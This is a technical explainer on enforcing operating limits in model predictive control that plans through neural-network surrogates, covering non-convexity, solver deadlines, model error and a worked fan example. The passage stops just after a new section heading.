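# Enforcing operational limits when a controller optimises through a learned model: non-convexity, solver deadlines and model error

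## Planning through a learned model, and what it means to enforce a limit

Model predictive control (MPC) runs a machine or an industrial plant by using a mathematical model to plan several steps ahead, carrying out only the first step, then taking new measurements and planning again. Process engineers and roboticists use it widely. One attraction is that operators can write limits, such as a maximum temperature or a minimum flow, into the planning problem, so that a plan that breaks one does not count as a solution. In a newer variant, the model is a neural network fitted to data from the plant or from a slow simulation of it. Including a limit in the planning problem then does not guarantee that the plant will stay within it. How closely the plant keeps to the limit depends on the software that searches for the plan, the time it has, and the accuracy of the network.

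### The loop, in a cooling plant

*Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (Boldocký, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026) models a data centre's chiller plant. Several chillers in parallel cool water, pumps send it to the servers, and it returns warm. At every step the controller chooses, for each chiller, whether it runs, how cold its evaporator should be and how much water passes through it. The plant's state, which describes its present condition, consists of the supply temperature in each chiller loop and the temperature of the returning water. Electricity is the main cost. Pump power grows with the cube of the flow, and a chiller's efficiency depends on how close it runs to full capacity, so the cheapest way to divide a given heat load among the chillers is not obvious. The temperatures have lower and upper bounds, no chiller may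 deliver more than its capacity, and at least one must always be on.

Most operators handle this with rules, such as switching on another chiller when the load on the running ones passes a threshold. These rules react to the current load, whereas an MPC controller works through a cycle.

1. Measure the temperatures and flows. Where a needed quantity has no sensor, a separate algorithm (a state estimator) infers it from the others.
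2. Predict, with the model, the temperatures that a candidate sequence of actions would produce.
3. Optimise: change the sequence until the predicted cost is as low as the solver can make it with every limit respected.
4. Apply the first action of the sequence and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from the new measurements.

The controller discards most of each plan so that it can use the next measurement to correct the errors of the last prediction. The number of future steps in a plan is the horizon. The time between two actions is the control interval, which is also the deadline for computing the next action. It may be five minutes for a building controller and a few thousandths of a second for a robot.

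### Why a surrogate, and what its gradients are for

Step 2 happens many times within one interval, so the model has to be fast, and detailed physical models are slow. Engineers predict where hot spots will form in a server hall using computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the room into small cells and solves the equations of airflow and heat transfer in each. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI*, report that one finely meshed simulation of a very large data centre takes hours or even days. For their own test case, a hall in Singapore with 60 racks and about 340,000 cells, they reduced the time to around five minutes on one graphics processor. They ran 500 of these simulations with varying cooling settings and server loads, and trained a neural network on 400 of them. The network predicts the hall's temperatures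 and airflow in about 0.01 seconds.

A network in this role is called a surrogate model, and its advantage is speed. Suppose a plan covers 12 steps and the solver revises it 100 times before settling. That requires at least 1,200 model evaluations, which would take 100 hours at five minutes each, or 12 seconds at 0.01 seconds each. *Fast 3D Surrogate Modeling for Data Center Thermal Management* (Sarkar, Guillen-Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed-up of about 20,000 times for surrogates of the same kind. The same reasoning applies to quite different plants. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (Halilovic and Zhang, 2026) uses a surrogate because detailed thermal models are too slow to optimise against while a laser moves over steel.

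Besides being fast, a neural network is easy to differentiate. It is a long composition of simple operations with known derivatives, so software can use the chain rule to calculate how the output changes with the input. This is called automatic differentiation. During training, it computes the derivative of the prediction error with respect to the network's weights. The same method works for planning, where the weights stay fixed and it computes the derivative of a predicted temperature with respect to a planned action, called the action gradient.

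Suppose that one extra unit of water flow now lowers the temperature at the next step by 0.5 °C, and that 80 per cent of any temperature difference survives from each step to the next. The extra flow then lowers the temperature three steps from now by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 °C. With a network $f_\theta$ that computes the next state from the present state $x$ and action $u$, the factors vary from step to step and depend on the plan under consideration, but the multiplication is the same:

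$$\frac{\partial x_3}{\partial u_0}=\left.\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial x}\right|_{2}\left.\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial x}\right|_{1}\left.\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial u}\right|_{0}$$

Without such derivatives, the solver would have to slightly change each planned action in turn and rerun the model each time. With ten actions at each of 12 steps, every revision of the plan would need 120 extra runs over the horizon.

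Passing derivatives from a machine-learning library to a solver used to be awkward. In *Learning for CasADi*, Salzmann, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2023) built a tool that passes the output of a network from PyTorch, a common training library, with its first and second derivatives, to CasADi, a toolkit for writing optimisation problems that calls established solvers. In one demonstration, they plan the least-effort path of a fish swimming upstream past a stone. The network supplies the turbulent current, and the fish's top speed, the river banks and the stone enter as constraints. The open-source solver IPOPT then finds the path. Planning for a cooling plant is the same kind of problem, with heat in place of the current and temperature bounds in place of the banks.

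### The problem in general form

Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, set out the general MPC problem. With a learned model, and without the terms for disturbances and for the final state, it reads:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f_\theta(x_k,u_k),\qquad x_k\in\mathcal X,\qquad u_k\in\mathcal U,\qquad x_0=\text{the measured state}$$

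Here $N$ is the horizon and $\ell$ is the cost of one step, such as the electricity it uses. The set $\mathcal U$ contains the permitted actions and $\mathcal X$ the permitted states. A feasible plan is a sequence of actions that meets every condition. When $f_\theta$ is linear, the cost quadratic and the limits linear, solvers can handle large problems very quickly. Nonlinear MPC removes these restrictions but takes more computing time.

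A controller can check an action limit without a model, and a valve cannot open past fully open, whatever command it receives. State limits are harder to enforce because only $x_0$ comes from sensors. Every later $x_k$ is a prediction, so satisfying $x_k\in\mathcal X$ does not guarantee that the plant's actual state will stay within the limits.

### Hard and soft constraints

As written above, the limits are hard constraints: a plan that breaks one is no solution at all. This causes trouble on the day when no feasible plan exists, perhaps because the heat load exceeds what the chillers can remove, or because the water is already too warm when the controller takes its measurement. The problem then has no solution, and the controller must still send something to the plant. Engineers therefore often soften the state limits. They replace $T_k\le T_{\max}$ with

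$$T_k\le T_{\max}+s_k,\qquad s_k\ge 0$$

and add $w\sum_k s_k$ to the cost. The slack variable $s_k$ measures by how much the plan exceeds the limit at step $k$, and the weight $w$ sets the price of doing so.

Whether a soft constraint is weaker than a hard one depends on its penalty weight $w$. In theory, the two give the same answer once $w$ exceeds the constraint's shadow price, which is the rate at which the objective worsens as the limit is tightened. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, using the same model and solver to keep every room in simulated buildings within its comfort band. The results on 30 training scenarios agreed with the theory. At weights of 100,000 and 10,000 watts per degree of violation, the soft controller's overall score was within 0.2 per cent of the hard controller's.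 At 3,000, its comfort loss was six times as high as the hard controller's, while its energy cost and carbon were 3 per cent lower. At 1,000, it in effect stopped enforcing the comfort band.

The shadow price also varies between buildings. On 48 buildings that were not used to choose the weight, 10,000 was too low, and comfort loss nearly doubled relative to the hard constraint. A very high weight avoids this, but it then reproduces the hard constraint. Conversely, when the hard problem had no solution, Chen and colleagues had the controller minimise the violation first and the cost second, which amounts to a soft constraint with an infinite weight. Even their hard-constrained controller recorded some discomfort, presumably where no permissible action existed or the model's prediction was wrong. Their model was a simple heat balance that predicted one step ahead, so these numbers do not reflect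 the difficulties a neural network would introduce.

A plan can satisfy every hard constraint up to its horizon and still leave the plant in a state from which no feasible plan exists. Recursive feasibility rules this out. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) defines it to mean that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Controllers do not have this property automatically, so designers usually add a condition on the last state of the plan to ensure it.

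### Convex problems and local solvers

Whether a solver can be relied on to find a feasible plan depends largely on whether the problem is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it. In a convex optimisation problem, the cost and the inequality constraints are convex functions and the equality constraints are linear, so the set of feasible points is convex. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives a short proof that any local optimum of such a problem is also a global optimum. Suppose a solver has found a local optimum, but a better feasible point exists far away. Every point on the line between the two is feasible because the feasible set is convex, and the cost falls from the first step along that line because the cost function is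 convex. There are therefore better feasible points right next to the solver's point, which contradicts its being a local optimum.

In a non-convex problem, a local minimum need not be the global one. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of $x^3-3x$, which has a local minimum at $x=1$ but decreases without bound as $x$ becomes more negative. Most practical software for non-convex problems, including IPOPT, uses local solvers, which start from a guess and follow derivatives until they reach a nearby point they cannot improve. These solvers can handle large problems, but Boyd and Vandenberghe note that they provide no information about how far the result is from the global optimum. Methods that find the global optimum exist, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with problem size. Planning through a neural network is in general non-convex because the network is a nonlinear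 function and enters the problem as an equality constraint.

Salzmann and colleagues show how much a solver's starting guess can matter. In their second demonstration, a flight path has to avoid an obstacle represented only by a neural network model of the scene. They first solved an easier problem without the network to get a rough path through points known to be clear, then used that path as IPOPT's starting guess for the full problem. Starting a solver from an earlier or simpler solution is called a warm start. In MPC, the plan from the previous interval, shifted by one step, is a natural warm start because it is usually close to a good plan for the current interval.

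### The claim about data centres

The main alternative to MPC with a learned model is a deep reinforcement learning (DRL) policy, a neural network that developers train by trial and error, usually in simulation, to map measurements directly to actions. It is fast because it solves no optimisation problem at run time, but engineers cannot write a temperature limit into it as a constraint. Instead, developers use penalties during training to discourage violations, and they can add a separate filter that corrects unsafe actions the policy outputs.

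Cao and colleagues say that DRL's major drawback is its handling of complex constraints, and that a limitation of MPC is the delay of solving an optimisation online. They propose combining nonlinear MPC with their surrogate model. Because the surrogate is differentiable from end to end, the controller could use its action gradients to find good sequences of actions "while guaranteeing that DC operation constraints are satisfied" (DC stands for data centre). They expect this to be more transparent than a black-box DRL agent, because the limits are stated explicitly in the problem, and they hope it would reassure risk-averse operators. They add that the constrained problem is usually difficult to solve because it is nonlinear and non-convex, and that solving it in real time needs advanced algorithms.

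This is a suggestion for future work. The paper's experiment tests how well the network reproduces CFD results, and doesn't include a controller or an optimiser that chooses actions. The proposed guarantee also holds only if the solver solves the problem, which is of a kind that solvers often have difficulty solving. According to Gonzalez Arango and colleagues, an MPC controller satisfies its constraints by design if engineers have tuned it adequately and the solver treats the constraints as hard. With a learned model, the predictions must also be right.

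### Three ways to break a limit

Two kinds of limit violation can be set aside. In the first, no feasible plan exists, so no controller could have kept the limit. In the second, the operator has set the penalty on a soft constraint too low, so the solver breaks the limit because doing so gives a better objective value. The remaining violations are those where the plant could have stayed within its limits and the operator wanted it to.

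The solver may fail to find a feasible plan even when one exists. Take the condition $x^3-3x+3\le 0$, which holds for every $x$ below about −2.1. A local solver that starts at $x=2$ and reduces the violation step by step stops at $x=1$, where the left-hand side equals 1 and rises in both directions, so the problem appears infeasible. Artelys' *Return codes*, a manual page for the commercial solver Knitro, lists this outcome as convergence to an infeasible point and advises users who believe that a solution exists to try several starting points. A local solver can also stop at a plan that breaks no limit but wastes electricity compared with the best plan. Much of the criticism of non-convex optimisation concerns this milder problem.

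The solver may also run out of time. Wolfram's *IPOPTReturnCode* lists "maximum CPU time exceeded" separately from convergence to a point of local infeasibility. COIN-OR, the project that maintains IPOPT, documents a further limit on wall-clock time, the kind of limit a plant imposes. When time runs out, the controller has only an unfinished plan, which for many solvers, including IPOPT, may violate the constraints even according to the model. The controller can apply that plan anyway, continue with the plan from the previous interval, or switch to a simple, trusted fallback controller.

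The last possibility is that the plan is feasible in the model but not in the plant. The solver then correctly reports an optimal solution, and no return code warns that the water will get too warm. Optimisation makes this problem worse than the surrogate's average error would suggest. Cooling costs money, so the cheapest plan tends to let the predicted temperature rise to the limit, where any underestimate by the network becomes a violation. The surrogate of Cao and colleagues has a median error of 0.18 °C, but they say only that the bulk of its errors lie within 2.5 °C. They measured those errors against CFD simulations, which can themselves be off by up to a degree even when well calibrated.

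The standard remedy is constraint tightening, in which the engineer gives the optimiser a stricter limit than the real one and accepts that the margin uses more electricity. The right size for the margin is hard to determine from a test of prediction accuracy. Halilovic and Zhang compared two surrogates with nearly identical errors in open-loop tests, which only compare predictions with recorded or simulated data. The two behaved very differently in closed loop, where each action affects the states that the controller meets next.

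Non-convexity directly causes only one of these failures, the missed plan. It can make a timeout more likely by lengthening the search, but a large convex problem can also overrun a short interval. It is unrelated to model error, since a linear model can be just as wrong about a plant as a nonlinear one. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a neural network for buildings whose predicted temperature is a convex function of the planned actions, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a bad local optimum. The paper still softens the upper temperature limit with slack variables, citing prediction errors and overheating that is temporarily unavoidable.

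## Mathematics: why a neural network makes the planning problem non-convex

### Where convexity is lost

A convex program allows only affine equality constraints (linear apart from a constant term). When the model is a typical neural network, the equations that tie each predicted state to the previous state and action are not affine, which makes the planning problem non-convex. Even a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, is enough to show this. The pairs $(z,y)=(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both satisfy $y=\mathrm{relu}(z)$, but their midpoint $(0,\,0.5)$ does not, since $\mathrm{relu}(0)=0$, so the set of permissible pairs is not convex. This is true even though ReLU is a convex function, because an equality constraint admits only the points on the function's graph, and a graph with a bend in it is never a convex set.

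In Halilovic and Zhang's laser controller, the only non-convex part is the equation that sets the predicted temperatures equal to the network's output. The objective adds the squared laser power, the squared changes in power and a linear penalty on slack. The power must lie between 0 and 20 watts, and the predicted peak temperature between 760 and 800 kelvin. This objective and these limits would fit into a convex program.

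Engineers can remove these equations by substitution. If $h(x)\le 0$ expresses the limit, such as temperature minus maximum temperature, then the limit at the third step becomes

$$h\Big(f_\theta\big(f_\theta(f_\theta(x_0,u_0),u_1),u_2\big)\Big)\le 0.$$

Only the actions remain as unknowns, but each limit now contains nested copies of the network, three at the third step and twelve at the twelfth. This moves the non-convexity from the equations into the limits. Designers of convex surrogates rely on the fact that an inequality $c(u)\le 0$ describes a convex set when $c$ is convex, but an ordinary trained network is generally not convex. Even a convex surrogate would suit only an upper limit, because the actions that keep a convex function *above* 760 kelvin do not in general form a convex set.

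Substitution does not change which plans are feasible, but it can change how a solver reaches them. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2024), in *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems*, embedded networks in a power-grid problem and solved it with IPOPT. In one formulation they kept the values of every layer as separate variables linked by equations, and in another they substituted everything into one nested expression. With a network of 7,000 parameters, the solver needed 468 iterations for the first formulation and 49 for the second. With 25,000 parameters, it needed 642 and 41. Each iteration was slower with the nested expression, so fewer iterations do not necessarily mean a faster solve.

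### A network with three units

An invented example is small enough to work through by hand. A fan cools a room, its speed $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the controller plans a single step. A network with three ReLU units predicts by how many degrees Celsius the room will exceed its temperature limit:

$$c(u)=3-10\,\mathrm{relu}(u)+20\,\mathrm{relu}(u-0.25)-25\,\mathrm{relu}(u-0.5)$$

The controller minimises $u$, since a slower fan uses less electricity, subject to $c(u)\le 0$.

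With the fan off, the predicted room temperature is 3 °C over the limit. This excess falls as the fan speeds up, reaching 0.5 °C at $u=0.25$, where the second unit switches on and the excess starts to rise again. It is back to 3 °C at $u=0.5$. Beyond that, the third unit lowers it to zero at $u=0.7$, and at full speed the prediction is 4.5 °C below the limit. The feasible speeds therefore run from 0.7 to 1, and the best is 0.7. The optimisation problem is the same whether the hump in the middle is real, because middling speeds draw hot exhaust air back into the intake, or an artefact of sparse training data.

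Suppose a local solver starts at $u=0.1$, where the excess is 2 °C and falls by 10 °C per unit of speed. It replaces the curve by its tangent and moves to $u=0.3$, where the tangent crosses zero. The true excess there is 1 °C, and the slope has changed sign. According to the new tangent, slowing the fan would meet the limit, and the slower setting that uses the least power is off, where the excess is 3 °C. Practical solvers guard against this by shortening a step until it makes progress. If the solver halves each step until the violation falls, the speeds are 0.1, 0.3, 0.225, 0.2625, 0.246 and so on towards 0.25. A deadline that cut this search short would leave a larger excess. At 0.25 the violation rises in both directions, so the solver stops, still 0.5 °C over the limit, and reports that it has found no feasible plan.

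Here the solver misses a feasible plan even though it has unlimited time and, by assumption, a perfect model. Every start below 0.5 ends at 0.25, and every start above 0.5 ends at 0.7, which is feasible. Repeated starts work well for one fan, because ten random starts would all miss the feasible speeds only about once in a thousand tries. They work poorly for many fans. With ten such fans, each with its own room and its own limit, a random start leads to a feasible plan only if all ten speeds begin above 0.5, which also happens about once in a thousand tries. An engineer could solve for each fan separately when the rooms are separate, but not when actions affect the same temperatures or each other's later effects.

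### Softening the limit

An engineer might replace the hard limit with a penalty and minimise $u+\rho\max(0,c(u))$, where $\rho$ is the penalty per degree over the limit. The result depends on $\rho$.

| Price $\rho$ per °C | Global optimum | Other local optimum |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.067 | fan off, 3 °C over | none |
| 0.067 to 0.1 | fan off, 3 °C over | 0.7 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.25, 0.5 °C over | 0.7 |
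| above 0.9 | 0.7, within the limit | 0.25, 0.5 °C over |

The penalised objective is $0.25+0.5\rho$ at speed 0.25 and 0.7 at speed 0.7, so the two are equal at the threshold $\rho=0.9$. The shadow price at $u=0.7$ is only about 0.067, because tightening the limit by 1 °C there would take an extra 1/15 of fan speed. In a convex problem, any $\rho$ above the shadow price would make 0.7 the global optimum. Here it only makes 0.7 a local optimum, and $\rho$ must exceed 0.9, or 13.5 times the shadow price, before 0.7 is the best point overall.

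Raising the penalty weight $\rho$ doesn't help a solver that is already on the wrong side. The slope of the penalised objective is $1-10\rho$ just left of 0.25 and $1+10\rho$ just right of it, so 0.25 remains a local optimum for every weight above 0.1. A solver that starts at 0.1 will still end at 0.25 if the weight is a million. Halilovic and Zhang soften the lower limit of their temperature window with a weight of a million, against a weight of 1 on laser power, and argue that the optimiser will drive the slack to zero whenever the plant can physically reach the limit. That is true of the global optimum, but they use IPOPT, which looks for a local optimum, and a local optimum can keep some slack at any weight.

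### What the solvers return

Most solvers for such problems belong to one of two families. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) repeatedly replaces the problem by a simpler one with a quadratic cost and tangents in place of the constraints, as in the fan example. Interior-point solvers such as IPOPT add a barrier to the cost that grows without bound as a plan approaches a limit, and then gradually reduce the barrier's weight. Both kinds search for a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a problem that minimises $f(x)$ subject to $g_i(x)\le 0$ and $h_j(x)=0$, Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2025), in *Differentiable-by-design Nonlinear Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, state them as

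$$\nabla f+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i+\sum_j\nu_j\nabla h_j=0,\qquad g_i\le 0,\quad h_j=0,\quad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \lambda_i g_i=0.$$

The first equation requires the slopes of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, to cancel the slope of the cost. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the shadow price of limit $i$, and the last condition sets it to zero if the limit has not been reached. At a fan speed of 0.7, the cost has slope 1 and the constraint has slope −15, so $1-15\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1/15$, as before.

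Every local optimum satisfies the KKT conditions, as long as the constraints meet certain regularity requirements. But the conditions involve only first derivatives, so a saddle point, where the objective is flat but decreases in some direction, can satisfy them too. COIN-OR's documentation explains IPOPT's message "Optimal Solution Found" as a "(locally) optimal point within the desired tolerances". This limitation matters less for enforcing limits than for finding the best plan, because a KKT point meets every constraint according to the model, to within the tolerance, even when a much better plan exists elsewhere.

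The other outcomes matter more for limits. When IPOPT can no longer make acceptable progress on the full problem, it enters a restoration phase, which concentrates on reducing the constraint violation. If this phase ends at a local minimum of the total violation that is not zero, IPOPT reports "Converged to a point of local infeasibility. Problem may be infeasible." The fan speed of 0.25 is such a point. According to the documentation, the algorithm may merely be stuck there. The restoration phase can also fail outright, and COIN-OR lists degenerate constraints and incorrect derivatives among the possible causes. A kink may have a similar effect, because the derivative the solver receives there is correct on only one side.

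None of these messages proves that no feasible plan exists. They are a good reason to switch to the fallback controller, but an operator who finds one in the log can't conclude that the plant was unable to stay within its limits.

### Kinks and smoothing

Solvers of both families use second derivatives, or estimates of them, to decide how far to step. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out that the ReLU function is continuous but has no derivative at its kink, and that its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Away from its kinks, a ReLU network therefore provides no curvature to guide the step. Near a kink, a local approximation built on one side can be badly wrong on the other, which is why the fan solver kept overshooting 0.25.

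Parker and colleagues used only smooth units, to satisfy the solvers' assumptions. *MathOptAI.jl* (2025) describes their tool for embedding trained networks in optimisation problems. By default, however, the tool represents ReLU in its non-smooth form, including in an example that uses IPOPT. An engineer who keeps the defaults may therefore give a derivative-based solver a problem with thousands of kinks.

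A neural network can approximate a function's values and slopes accurately but still get its curvature wrong. *The limitation of neural nets for approximation and optimization* (2023) compares surrogates with the true functions on two sets of standard test problems. Networks with ReLU or its variants approximated the values and gradients better than those with other units. But second derivatives were highly inaccurate for every kind of network in the comparison except those built from SiLU, a smooth unit that multiplies its input by a sigmoid.

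One way around the problem is to use a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from how the gradient changes between steps instead of computing exact second derivatives. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control* (2024), IPOPT could not solve a control problem posed through a neural network when it used exact second derivatives, but it converged to local minima once the researchers switched to a quasi-Newton method. They suspected that their problem was close to having no proper minimum, but did not investigate further. Parker and colleagues had no such trouble with their smooth networks. On a network with 592 million parameters, IPOPT converged in 42 iterations with exact second derivatives and in 56 with estimated ones.

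Another is to round off the kinks. Halilovic and Zhang trained their network with ordinary ReLU units and replaced these with a smooth algebraic function only when they embedded the network in the controller. A common function of this type is

$$r_\varepsilon(z)=\tfrac12\left(z+\sqrt{z^2+\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The algebraic approximation lies above ReLU by at most $\varepsilon/2$, with the largest gap at the kink. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ the gap is at most 0.0005. Halilovic and Zhang give the same bound for their replacement, which they found restored reliable steps in IPOPT. Softplus, $\frac1\alpha\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})$, also smooths the kink. A larger $\alpha$ brings it closer to ReLU but makes the bend sharper. *Non-Intrusive Hyperreduction by a Physics-Augmented Neural Network with Second-Order Sobolev Training* (2026) likens softplus's second derivative to a sharp Gaussian and describes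 this as a drawback when a network has to learn curvature. The algebraic approximation has a similar second derivative, which at $\varepsilon=0.001$ peaks at 500 and is close to zero a short distance away.

Light smoothing makes the solver converge more reliably, but it doesn't change where the solver converges. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ in all three units, the predicted excess still has a local minimum at a fan speed of 0.25, where it is now 0.51 °C instead of 0.5 °C. Heavy smoothing removes this minimum, but only by making the model wrong. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the predicted excess falls steadily as the fan speeds up, and a solver starting at a speed of 0.1 reaches a plan that satisfies the smoothed limit. That plan sets the speed to about 0.59, where the original network predicts an excess of 1.6 °C.

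### How hard the problem is in general

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can always find a feasible plan when one exists and always finish quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has any input for which linear conditions on its inputs and outputs all hold. For a controller, the inputs are the planned actions and the outputs are the predicted temperatures, so the problem is whether a feasible plan exists. The theorem covers whole horizons as well as single steps, because applying a ReLU network repeatedly gives a deeper ReLU network.

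A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check. Here, the check is to run the proposed plan through the network and compare the result with the limits. But despite decades of work on thousands of NP-complete problems, no one has found an algorithm that solves every case of any of them in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such an algorithm for one of these problems could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time.

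The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is satisfied. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression $1-\mathrm{relu}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one of the three entries in a clause is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and a bound on its output requires the total to equal the number of clauses. Because network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, the proof needs a further constraint to exclude them. Requiring $x-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-0.5)\le 0$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 does so, because the left-hand side is zero at both ends and positive in between. The expression printed in the paper's appendix also allows values in the middle, but the error is easy to fix and the theorem still holds. With two separate permissible values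 per input, 50 inputs have $2^{50}$ combinations, and the slopes at one combination do not reliably show whether a distant one is feasible.

Settling for a local optimum doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, showed that checking whether a given point is a local optimum can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even for a quadratic cost with linear constraints. Ahmadi and Hall (2017), in *ORF 523 Lecture 14*, present the result as a correction to the widespread belief that local optimisation is easy. For example, the cost $x_1^2+x_2^2-4x_1x_2$, with both variables at least zero, has zero gradient at the origin, so the KKT conditions hold there. Increasing either variable alone raises the cost, but increasing both by the same amount $t$ changes it by $-2t^2$, so the origin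 is not a local optimum. This is easy to discover with two variables, but with many, the only improving move may involve one particular combination of variables out of exponentially many.

The first-order test is easy for smooth problems because it only involves calculating gradients, but kinks can make it hard. According to *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023), a first-order test for piecewise-linear functions is already intractable in the worst case, even if an approximate answer is enough. Algorithms for non-smooth problems therefore often aim for a weaker condition. In *Policy Optimization for Unknown Systems using Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2025) define a Clarke stationary point as one where some weighted average of the nearby gradients is zero. The fan's predicted excess has such a point at 0.25, where the slope changes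 from −10 to +10. It has another at 0.5, where the slope changes from +10 to −15, even though the excess is at a local maximum of 3 °C there.

All of these are worst-case results for families of problems that grow without limit, including networks built to encode puzzles such as 3-SAT. They don't establish how long a particular problem of fixed size takes to solve, and a network that has learned the behaviour of a cooling plant may be far more regular. The fan problem is easy to solve completely. Its three units allow eight on–off patterns, but only three occur between speeds 0 and 1, and within each the prediction is a straight line. The ranges from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 0.5 contain no feasible speed, and the range from 0.5 to 1 gives a speed of 0.7. Integer programming automates this kind of search. Lan (2024), in *Efficient model predictive control for nonlinear systems modelled by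 deep neural networks*, uses it with a binary variable for each unit, though the computing time grows rapidly with the network and the horizon. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLU units each, too many to check all $2^{300}$ patterns individually, but their algorithm could ignore many of the units and proved several properties.

The number of planned actions matters as well as the size of the network. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, shows that testing for a local optimum takes polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed, for functions made of flat pieces and written out as an explicit formula. The exponent rises with the number of variables, and Ye gives evidence that this is unavoidable. Some controllers have very few variables; the laser controller chooses five future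 power levels at a time. Its network has 512 hidden units, but half of them process only measurements, so their values stay constant while the solver runs.

A recently announced refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not make the planning problem easier in practice. Many estimates of how long hard problems must take rest on this hypothesis, which implies that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it, and published a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so its advantage appears only on inputs far too large to arise in practice. The NP-completeness of the planning problem does not depend on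 the hypothesis.

A local solver can fail even on small problems. The theorems don't rule this out, because they are about algorithms that must succeed on every input. The fan problem is trivial for a method that examines all three ranges, but a gradient-following solver reaches the wrong answer from half of all starting points.

### When a small change in the measurement moves the plan

A controller solves a slightly different problem at every interval because the measured state has changed. The best plan changes continuously with the measured state when the model and limits are linear and the cost is a strictly convex quadratic, but it can jump when the model is a neural network.

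In the fan example, replace the 3 in $c(u)$ by $s$, the predicted excess with the fan off, which depends on the temperature the controller has just measured. At $s=2.5$, a speed of 0.25 brings the room exactly to its limit. At $s=2.51$, the same speed leaves the room 0.01 °C too warm, and the lowest feasible speed is 0.667. A rise of 0.01 °C in $s$ therefore moves the best fan speed from 25 to 67 per cent. For $s$ between 0 and 2.5, the feasible speeds form two separate ranges, the lower running from $s/10$ to $0.5-s/10$. As $s$ rises, this lower range shrinks to a single point at 0.25 and then vanishes.

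In *Differentiable-by-design Nonlinear Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, Zuliani and colleagues warn that the solutions of nonlinear problems may be "nonsmooth or even discontinuous" as the parameters vary. They also list standard conditions under which a local solution moves smoothly. Roughly, the cost must curve upwards in every direction that the binding limits leave open, no binding limit may duplicate another, and each binding limit must have a positive shadow price. These conditions apply to one local solution at a time, so the best plan can still switch between two local solutions that each move smoothly.

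The paper's examples include a milder kind of jump, which occurs when several plans are equally good. In one, a car starting from rest has to reach a given position in the shortest time. Its first steering command has no effect because the car isn't moving yet, so any value is as good as another. The researchers changed the steering limit slightly, solved the problem again with IPOPT, and compared the new solution with a prediction based on derivatives. The discrepancy stayed at about 0.01 however small the change was, because the solver returned a different one of the equally good plans. The choice made almost no difference to the time taken. The two fan speeds, by contrast, differ greatly in cost, and only one of them remains feasible when $s$ rises above 2.5.

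If a solver found the best plan every time, sensor noise around $s=2.5$ would switch the fan back and forth between 25 and 67 per cent. Designers can discourage this by penalising changes in the control input. Halilovic and Zhang, for instance, weight the squared change in laser power ten times as heavily as the squared power. The penalty can't make a low fan speed feasible, however, once the lower feasible range has disappeared.

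A warm start also suppresses the switching, and the effect depends on whether $s$ falls or rises. If $s$ falls from 3 to 2, the solver starts from the previous speed of 0.7 and follows the upper range down to 0.633. The room stays within its limit, but the fan wastes electricity because a speed of 0.2 would now be enough. If $s$ rises past 2.5 while the fan is running at 0.25, the solver starts from that speed, finds that the violation grows in both directions, and reports that there is no feasible plan, although a speed of 0.667 would have kept the room within its limit.

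## Proofs: what still holds when the solver is stopped early

The fan in the earlier example must run at a speed of 0.7 or more to keep the room within its limit. Suppose a solver changes the speed by 0.05 per move and has time for two moves before the deadline. If it starts at 0.9, it reaches 0.8, which wastes electricity but leaves the room 1.5 °C below the limit. If it starts at 0.55, it reaches 0.65, which is closer to the best speed of 0.7 but puts the room 0.75 °C over the limit when the controller applies it, even if the model is perfect.

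Stopping a solver early is therefore safe only if its intermediate plans are feasible, and those of IPOPT and ordinary SQP may not be. Most remedies with proofs use the controller's plan from the previous interval.

### The shifted plan

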